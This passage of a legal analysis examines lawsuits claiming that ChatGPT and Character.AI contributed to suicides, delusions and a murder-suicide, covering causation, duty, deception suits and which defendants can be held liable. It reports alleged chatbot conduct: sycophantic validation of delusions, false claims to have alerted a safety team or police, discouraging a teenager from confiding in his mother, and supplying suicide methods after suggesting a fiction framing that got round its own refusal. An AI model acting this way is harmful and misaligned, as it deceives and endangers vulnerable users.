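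This is a good answer to the Raines' demand that ChatGPT end conversations automatically, but a poor answer to the suggestion that it could have kept talking while refusing to give any information about methods. As Brooks' lawyers point out, OpenAI trains its models to refuse other dangerous instructions, which is a closer comparison than copyright.

The copyright comparison helps the survivors less. Software can match a passage against known books, but it has no comparable way to tell a delusion from an amateur's enthusiasm for mathematics. Brooks can use Adler's test to argue that OpenAI had the means to detect the flattery, if not the delusion. He can also point to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that his discoveries were real at "approaching 0%" when he described them to it. He then began to doubt them. Gemini's answer shows that a safer reply was possible, though it was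 given only a summary, not weeks of conversation.

### Failure to warn

OpenAI could lose on failure to warn even if a jury found nothing wrong with the design. Under strict liability, a maker must warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. Under negligence, it must give the warnings a reasonably careful company would have given. Brooks' lawyers argue that such a company would have prominently displayed the risk of dependence and told users not to substitute GPT-4o for human relationships.

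OpenAI's admission about the sycophantic update helps Brooks because it came just before his crisis. In October 2025, after all the events in the seven suits, the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. That estimate helps the plaintiffs only if OpenAI had similar data earlier or could easily have collected it. The estimate also counts everyone with such signs, whatever the cause.

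Some of the most serious allegations concern safeguards that ChatGPT described but OpenAI did not have. Joshua Enneking spent hours on the day of his death telling ChatGPT about his plans. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told him earlier that such messages would lead to police intervention, but no human was reviewing the conversation and nobody came. ChatGPT also assured Brooks that it had sent his complaints to OpenAI's safety team. OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger a human review that way. If these accounts are true, a general notice that chatbots make mistakes would hardly have been an adequate warning, because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

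### Negligence and unfair competition

The alleged rush to launch matters most to the negligence claims, which concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the product. In April 2025, Altman argued that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". That argument is weaker for a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom treat it as a therapist.

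OpenAI's better reply is that it updated ChatGPT after the tests of May 2024. Brooks' lawyers themselves allege that ChatGPT changed greatly between 2023, when he began using it, and May 2025. If so, the tests are weak evidence about the version that allegedly harmed him, and his lawyers will need evidence of how OpenAI tested the later changes. They do have an email in which an OpenAI support agent told Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". A jury may find that damaging, although the agent may only have been responding to Brooks' own account.

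For the unfair-competition claim, Brooks' lawyers repeat the Raines' argument that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence. They allege that it used open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change Brooks' feelings and behaviour. The argument fits Adam Raine's conversations better than those of Brooks, who was asking about mathematics. Brooks also alleges that OpenAI committed fraud by marketing GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safety features often failed.

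In this claim, Brooks seeks only the return of what he paid for his subscription, but the court orders he requests could cost OpenAI far more. They would require safety warnings and the deletion of any models built from conversations that the company collected from him and other consumers without proper safeguards.

### Crimes as proof of negligence

The press release for the seven suits listed "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter" among the allegations, and Fortune (2025) repeated both terms. In the petition, the lawyers cite the two offences as grounds for negligence per se, as a civil jury cannot convict anyone of a crime. All four families rely on a section of California's Penal Code that forbids deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, but only Shamblin's parents also rely on the section on manslaughter.

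In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to persuade the jury of what a reasonable company would have done. With negligence per se, a statute supplies that standard. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant broke the statute, that the violation caused the harm, and that the statute exists to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. California law then presumes that the defendant was careless, though the defendant may try to rebut this. The plaintiff has to prove the violation only to the civil standard of more likely than not.

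The suicide statute clearly covers this kind of harm, but the word "deliberately" makes it difficult to apply, because the families must connect ChatGPT's replies to an intention that the law can attribute to OpenAI or Altman. Involuntary manslaughter requires more than ordinary carelessness but no intention to kill. Families who could prove manslaughter would already have proved negligence, so the allegation may add more to the case for punitive damages, and to the publicity, than to the negligence claim.

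Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI* describes Zane's parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. Courthouse News reports that Stephanie Gray made the same accusation in one of the next suits. Tech Justice Law also included the accusation in the cases it announced in October 2026.

Garcia's negligence per se claim relied instead on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, because the Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell. Those laws could not support a claim over harm to an adult, whereas California's suicide statute protects people of any age.

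### The coordinated proceeding

Coordination in California puts suits from different counties before one judge, who manages the evidence and the pre-trial motions. The suits stay separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. The lawyers who asked for coordination in November 2025 expected the first eight cases to require testimony from at least 20 corporate employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without it, they argued, OpenAI's staff would have to testify repeatedly, and different judges might rule differently on the same demurrer.

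OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the other seven plaintiffs and stood to lose that lead. OpenAI had already asked the court to pause proceedings, and a hearing on that request was due on 19 February.

Judge Stephen Murphy made the hearing unnecessary when he coordinated twelve cases in his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* of 3 February 2026 and stayed all of them until a judge took over the group. The stay barred challenges to the complaints and new motions about evidence, but the parties still had to discuss disputes over evidence they had already requested.

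At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told Judge Schulman that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Schulman approved a leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. MLex reports that he threatened to restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. By then the defendants included Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

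One of the newest suits, brought by the family of Mathias Habib, would stretch the theory of defect. Mathias was 15 and had no history of mental illness, according to the family's lawyers. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. A filter for explicit talk of self-harm might miss much of such a conversation, so the family may have to argue that ChatGPT should not discuss some ideas with children at all. That argument would come close to targeting the content that Judge Conway kept outside product liability in *Garcia*.

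### The states' deception suits

State governments have begun to sue OpenAI on a different basis. Florida filed on 1 June 2026, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first state-led suit against OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General relies partly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Garcia had also used against Character Technologies.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing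 power on safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

In a defect claim, the jury judges the product itself, while in a deception claim the court compares the product with what the company told people about it. A company could make a chatbot as safe as anyone knows how to make it and still deceive buyers by calling it safer than that. Describing a dangerous chatbot candidly would defeat the deception claim but would not make the design safe.

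Consumer-protection claims let the states more easily avoid two of the families' obstacles. These laws generally cover services as well as goods, so the states do not need a court to call ChatGPT a product. The states are also challenging OpenAI's advertising and public statements. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, so it hardly matters to that part of their case whether a language model's output is speech. The states must still identify statements specific enough to be false or misleading. OpenAI can dismiss a general promise of "safety" as opinion or aspiration, but an age rating would be harder to dismiss that way.

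## Causation, fault and who can be held responsible

A family suing over a death has to prove that the chatbot contributed to it and that each defendant shares legal responsibility for it. A state suing over deceptive advertising can usually win penalties without proving that the product hurt anyone in particular.

### Suicide and the chain of causation

In California, a defect or careless act is a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in causing it. The state's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but the defendant's conduct ordinarily doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Florida's courts also use the phrase "substantial factor" and ask whether such a contribution was more likely than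 not.

A defendant may argue that the suicide broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally accepted this argument, reasoning that a person who understands the act and chooses it is responsible for it. A leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a suit over the suicide of a man whom the defendants had allegedly threatened and humiliated. The appeal court held that a careless defendant is not liable if the victim could understand and control what he was doing, but can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental state in which he could not resist the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

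Adam Raine talked about his plans for weeks, which OpenAI can cite as evidence that he kept control of his actions. His parents can answer that he was 16 and that months of conversation with ChatGPT had weakened that control. *Tate* concerned negligent and intentional wrongs, so it is less clear how a judge would apply it to strict liability for a defective product.

Florida's courts often reach the same result by asking whether the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, which usually requires custody of the person. In her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway gave the example of a hospital that can supervise and restrain a patient. She found a duty in *Garcia* without custody but did not decide whether Sewell's own act broke the chain of causation.

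California's Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), holding that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can argue that a software company owes its users no greater duty than a pastor owes his congregation. The Raines' best answer is that *Nally* was mainly about failing to help, whereas they allege that ChatGPT made their son's condition worse.

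Even if a plaintiff proves causation, the victim's own fault can reduce or bar damages. California reduces damages by the victim's percentage of fault, including in strict liability cases. Since March 2023, Florida has barred recovery for most people who are more than half at fault for their own harm. If a jury had found Sewell 60 per cent at fault, his mother could have recovered nothing, while the same finding about Adam would leave his parents with 40 per cent of their damages. Juries judge children by what is reasonable for their age, so blaming either boy would be risky for the companies.

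### Two readings of Adam Raine's chats

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers wrote that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Claims Journal (2025). They added that he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

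According to the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The comparison proves little by itself, because ChatGPT usually writes more than its user does and a reply that gives the number of a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the referrals that OpenAI cites in its favour. The total does show that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide at length, which nobody disputes.

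OpenAI's figure has a similar weakness, because a reply can contain both a helpline number and dangerous information. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT first answered a question about a method with crisis resources. Adam then wrote that he was "building a character", and ChatGPT answered the question. Shortly before, ChatGPT had volunteered that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. A jury could count that exchange as a referral to help, as a user getting around a safeguard, or as ChatGPT showing him how to get around it.

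Other evidence supports OpenAI's claim that the referrals were frequent. *The Washington Post* analysed Adam's account data, supplied by his parents' lawyers, and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted suggestions to talk to trusted people. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes Adam's father finding helpline messages "again and again" in the chats. These accounts make it hard to argue that ChatGPT ignored the danger, but they don't settle whether repeating a phone number was an adequate response.

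The scores from OpenAI's moderation software are better evidence of what the company could have known. Of the 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 had a confidence score above 50 per cent and the other 196 scored 50 per cent or less. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam's total use grew by a similar proportion, so the share of his messages that concerned self-harm may hardly have changed. Twenty such messages a week should still worry a safety team, whatever else the user is writing about.

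The same software gave a self-harm score of 0 per cent to the last photograph Adam Raine uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide. The Raines can present this as a clear failure of the product, but it also weakens their argument that OpenAI's systems detected the emergency on the night he died. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for signs of crisis, and that doing so "would have revealed" the danger. This wording suggests that OpenAI had the ability but did not use it, which supports a claim of carelessness better than one of actual knowledge.

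The Raines' own complaint supports OpenAI's point about Adam's history. The day before he died, he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that Adam had been optimistic about his future until his final weeks and that the family had no idea he was suicidal. Both accounts can be true, since a teenager may hide such thoughts from his parents. Earlier illness also doesn't excuse a defendant that makes it worse. Under an old rule of injury law, a defendant is liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed.

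According to OpenAI, Adam wrote that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and been ignored. The family's lawyers quote ChatGPT telling him, after a difficult talk with his mother, that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Even if the people around Adam missed warning signs, a jury could find that ChatGPT helped keep those signs from them.

Davies (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* that OpenAI also blamed what it called Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company argued that he needed his parents' consent to use the product and should not have bypassed its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

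The misuse defence looks weak. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A maker could easily foresee teenagers ignoring its terms of use, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. A minor can also generally cancel a contract, and Garcia did so on Sewell's behalf for any agreement he had made with Character Technologies.

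Neither side's count can establish how the conversations affected Adam. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the family of selective quotation and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, the company reported that the Raines wanted to keep only part of them sealed. A jury that reads the chats in order can see what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and what Adam did next.

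### Harder cases

Garcia's theory of causation was that her son, Sewell, became dependent on the Daenerys Character. He was using the app as its makers intended, and she dates his decline to the months after he started. But in his last messages he wrote of coming "home", and a reader who didn't know what followed couldn't be sure what he meant. Garcia would have needed experts to separate the app's effect from that of the disorders his therapist diagnosed.

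Character Technologies' founders objected to Garcia's failure-to-warn claim because she had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's technology or habitually read the warnings that come with software. In Florida, a person who would not have read a warning cannot claim that its absence caused the harm. Conway accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if warned, because a plaintiff needn't allege a history of heeding warnings. Garcia would have had to convince a jury of this at trial.

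The Raines can point to a shorter chain of events. They allege that Adam attempted suicide four times in the last three weeks before his death, all after ChatGPT had begun giving him information about methods. In his final hours, it allegedly answered technical questions about the method he used. He had told ChatGPT that he planned to die in August, but he died in April. If the last conversation brought his death forward, it was a cause of that death even if he might have died later anyway. OpenAI can reply that he could have found the same information elsewhere, though a search engine would not also have encouraged him for months.

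Allan Brooks is alive, so the rules on suicide don't affect his claim and he can testify about what he believed and why. His supposed discovery also took shape in the chats, so it is hard to attribute to another source. OpenAI will probably argue that a 48-year-old should have consulted a mathematician before staking his career on it. The type of harm may be a greater difficulty for Brooks, because strict liability covers injury to people and property but not financial loss alone. He will need to show that the delusion was itself a psychiatric injury.

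Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, which allegedly led to her death. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their Connecticut home after months of conversation with the chatbot. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in San Francisco in December 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court the same month. Both estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people were conspiring against him. Lyons' complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe".

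That phrase is a concession that he was already vulnerable, but it may help his estate under *Tate*. A man who believes his mother is trying to kill him is a better example of someone who has lost control of his actions than a teenager who plans his death over several weeks. Lyons would still have to persuade a jury to compensate the estate of a man who killed his mother.

Adams' estate doesn't have to show that she used ChatGPT, because California extends strict liability to bystanders. Its main obstacle is that a deliberate killing like Soelberg's usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen something like it. The estate's most useful precedent may be *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him killed another driver by forcing him off the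 road. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because it had created the danger. ChatGPT's replies resemble that live broadcast in urging on a particular listener, but a radio station can foresee speeding far more easily than a chatbot maker can foresee a murder.

Even if the bank wins, the jury may assign much of the fault to Soelberg. For losses with no market price, such as her companionship, California generally makes each defendant pay only in proportion to its fault.

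Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause Lyons' federal suit on 13 April 2026. OpenAI had argued that the bank's state case covered the same events, but Seeborg doubted that it would resolve Lyons' claims. He wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams' death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. On the duty to warn, he wrote that the risk of violence towards others "may not be the same risk" as that of self-harm. He was explaining why the two suits could proceed in parallel, and he did not find that ChatGPT had caused either death.

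The victims of the Florida State University shooting had an even more distant connection to the chatbot. According to Law360, OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss one of the resulting suits, arguing that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's argument is strong against a claim that it failed to raise the alarm. The best-known duty to protect strangers comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), where California's Supreme Court imposed it on psychotherapists whose patients threaten identifiable people. Software companies are not therapists, and *Tarasoff* does not bind a court applying Florida law. The argument is weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Conway found a duty in *Garcia* because the defendants had allegedly created a risk they could control, and the plaintiff can ask another federal judge in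 Florida to reason the same way. She would still have to show that the shooting was foreseeable. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims that games, a film and websites had led a boy to shoot his schoolmates, partly because their makers could not have foreseen the shooting.

### From carelessness to intent

The amended *Raine* complaint accuses OpenAI of choosing to weaken ChatGPT's protections, not merely of testing them badly. The accusation depends on what OpenAI's rules required before the changes of May 2024 and February 2025. Edelson PC describes the original guidelines of July 2022 as a ban on any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but the text its lawyers quote is narrower. It required ChatGPT to refuse requests for "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". That rule might well cover a request for methods, but probably not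 a boy's message that he feels lonely and that life has no meaning.

The dates also complicate the theory. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, after OpenAI had replaced the 2022 guidelines, so he never lost a protection he once had. By the family's account, ChatGPT started discussing methods with him in January 2025, a month before the second change. The lawyers date the removal of the refusal rule to February 2025 in one passage and to May 2024 elsewhere.

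OpenAI's best defence against the charge of intent is that its rules never permitted what ChatGPT allegedly did. Both later versions of the rules prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT broke those rules, the product failed and OpenAI may be liable for a defect or for carelessness, but that is different from deciding to let a chatbot help a child die. The company also had an innocent reason to keep conversations about suicide going. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told *The New York Times* that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off after they mention suicide. ChatGPT was supposed to stay in the conversation and direct them to help.

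California allows punitive damages for "malice", which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the Raines don't have to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. They must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. In its February 2025 rules, OpenAI gave self-harm instructions as an example of harm the model might cause by obeying a user, which helps the Raines show that the company was aware of the risk. Their lawyers also allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024, but they do so "on information and belief", which means that they expect to find the evidence but do not yet have it. Documents showing that executives saw such data and loosened the rules anyway would matter more than the wording of the rules.

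Intent could also affect causation. Under *Tate*, a defendant that meant to cause serious distress can't escape liability by arguing that the victim controlled his own act. The Raines could qualify for punitive damages by proving conscious disregard of a danger, but that falls short of intent to cause distress, so *Tate*'s rule for careless defendants could still apply. The Raines can collect punitive damages only through the survival claim, because California doesn't generally allow them for wrongful death.

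### Google and the founders

Garcia had two theories for holding Google responsible for an app that another company sold. One was that Google made a component of the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial role in building the part into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google staff had first built the model underlying Character.AI, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computer chips.

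Conway found these allegations sufficient, but said Google would not be liable if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She also contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat manufacturer that had worked with Saturn on seat design. An earlier court had found that this collaboration did not make the manufacturer responsible for how the seats worked in the finished car.

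The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Conway inferred that Google might have known because its employees had warned in internal reports about LaMDA, the founders' earlier model. That inference is generous, since Google could have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing that another company's later app was defective.

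In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for an Islamic State attack because the group used the same services as everyone else. Google's position was similar on the question of substantial help, but Conway distinguished the case because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply. She argued instead that the company was the founders' "alter ego", meaning that they controlled it so completely, and for such an improper purpose, that the court could treat its acts as theirs. She alleged that they had set it up to avoid Google's safety rules and had left behind a shell when they returned to Google. Conway postponed the issue, giving Garcia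 time to gather evidence about jurisdiction and letting the founders renew their objection after 90 days. The case settled before any court ruled on whether the founders or Google were liable.

### Altman and Microsoft

Sam Altman can't easily contest jurisdiction, as Character Technologies' founders did, because he lives in California and the families are suing him there. The Raines name him in every claim except the one for unfair competition. A chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs simply because he runs it, so the Raines must show that he took part in them or directed them. The allegation that he rushed the launch of GPT-4o over his staff's objections is specific, but the launch was 11 months before Adam died. The rule change of February 2025 is closer to the death and more important to the theory of intent, but the complaint does not identify Altman as the person who ordered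 it.

Altman's role also affects whether the Raines can win punitive damages from OpenAI. California allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the malicious act, authorised it or approved it afterwards. If the Raines can prove that Altman knowingly sacrificed safety to beat Google, they can meet that requirement. Otherwise, they would have to find another senior person who made the decision.

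Later plaintiffs have kept Altman as a defendant but differ on whether to sue Microsoft. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco by Alice Carrier's mother, names Altman and three OpenAI companies and makes the same seven claims as *Raine*. Neither suit names Microsoft, though the Raines also sued ten unidentified investors who allegedly pressed OpenAI to launch GPT-4o early. Swift reports that by July 2026 other plaintiffs were suing Microsoft along with OpenAI. Adams' estate accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release while knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.

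Investing in a company does not by itself make the investor responsible for its products. Microsoft, like Google, also supplied computing power, and a plaintiff could use the same argument that succeeded against Google at the motion to dismiss. But Conway's reasoning depended on Google's alleged contribution to the model itself and on its employees' warnings about the technology. Adams' estate alleges that Microsoft approved the launch, which would be more direct evidence of responsibility than either of those if Microsoft really had a say in the decision and knew how little testing OpenAI had done.
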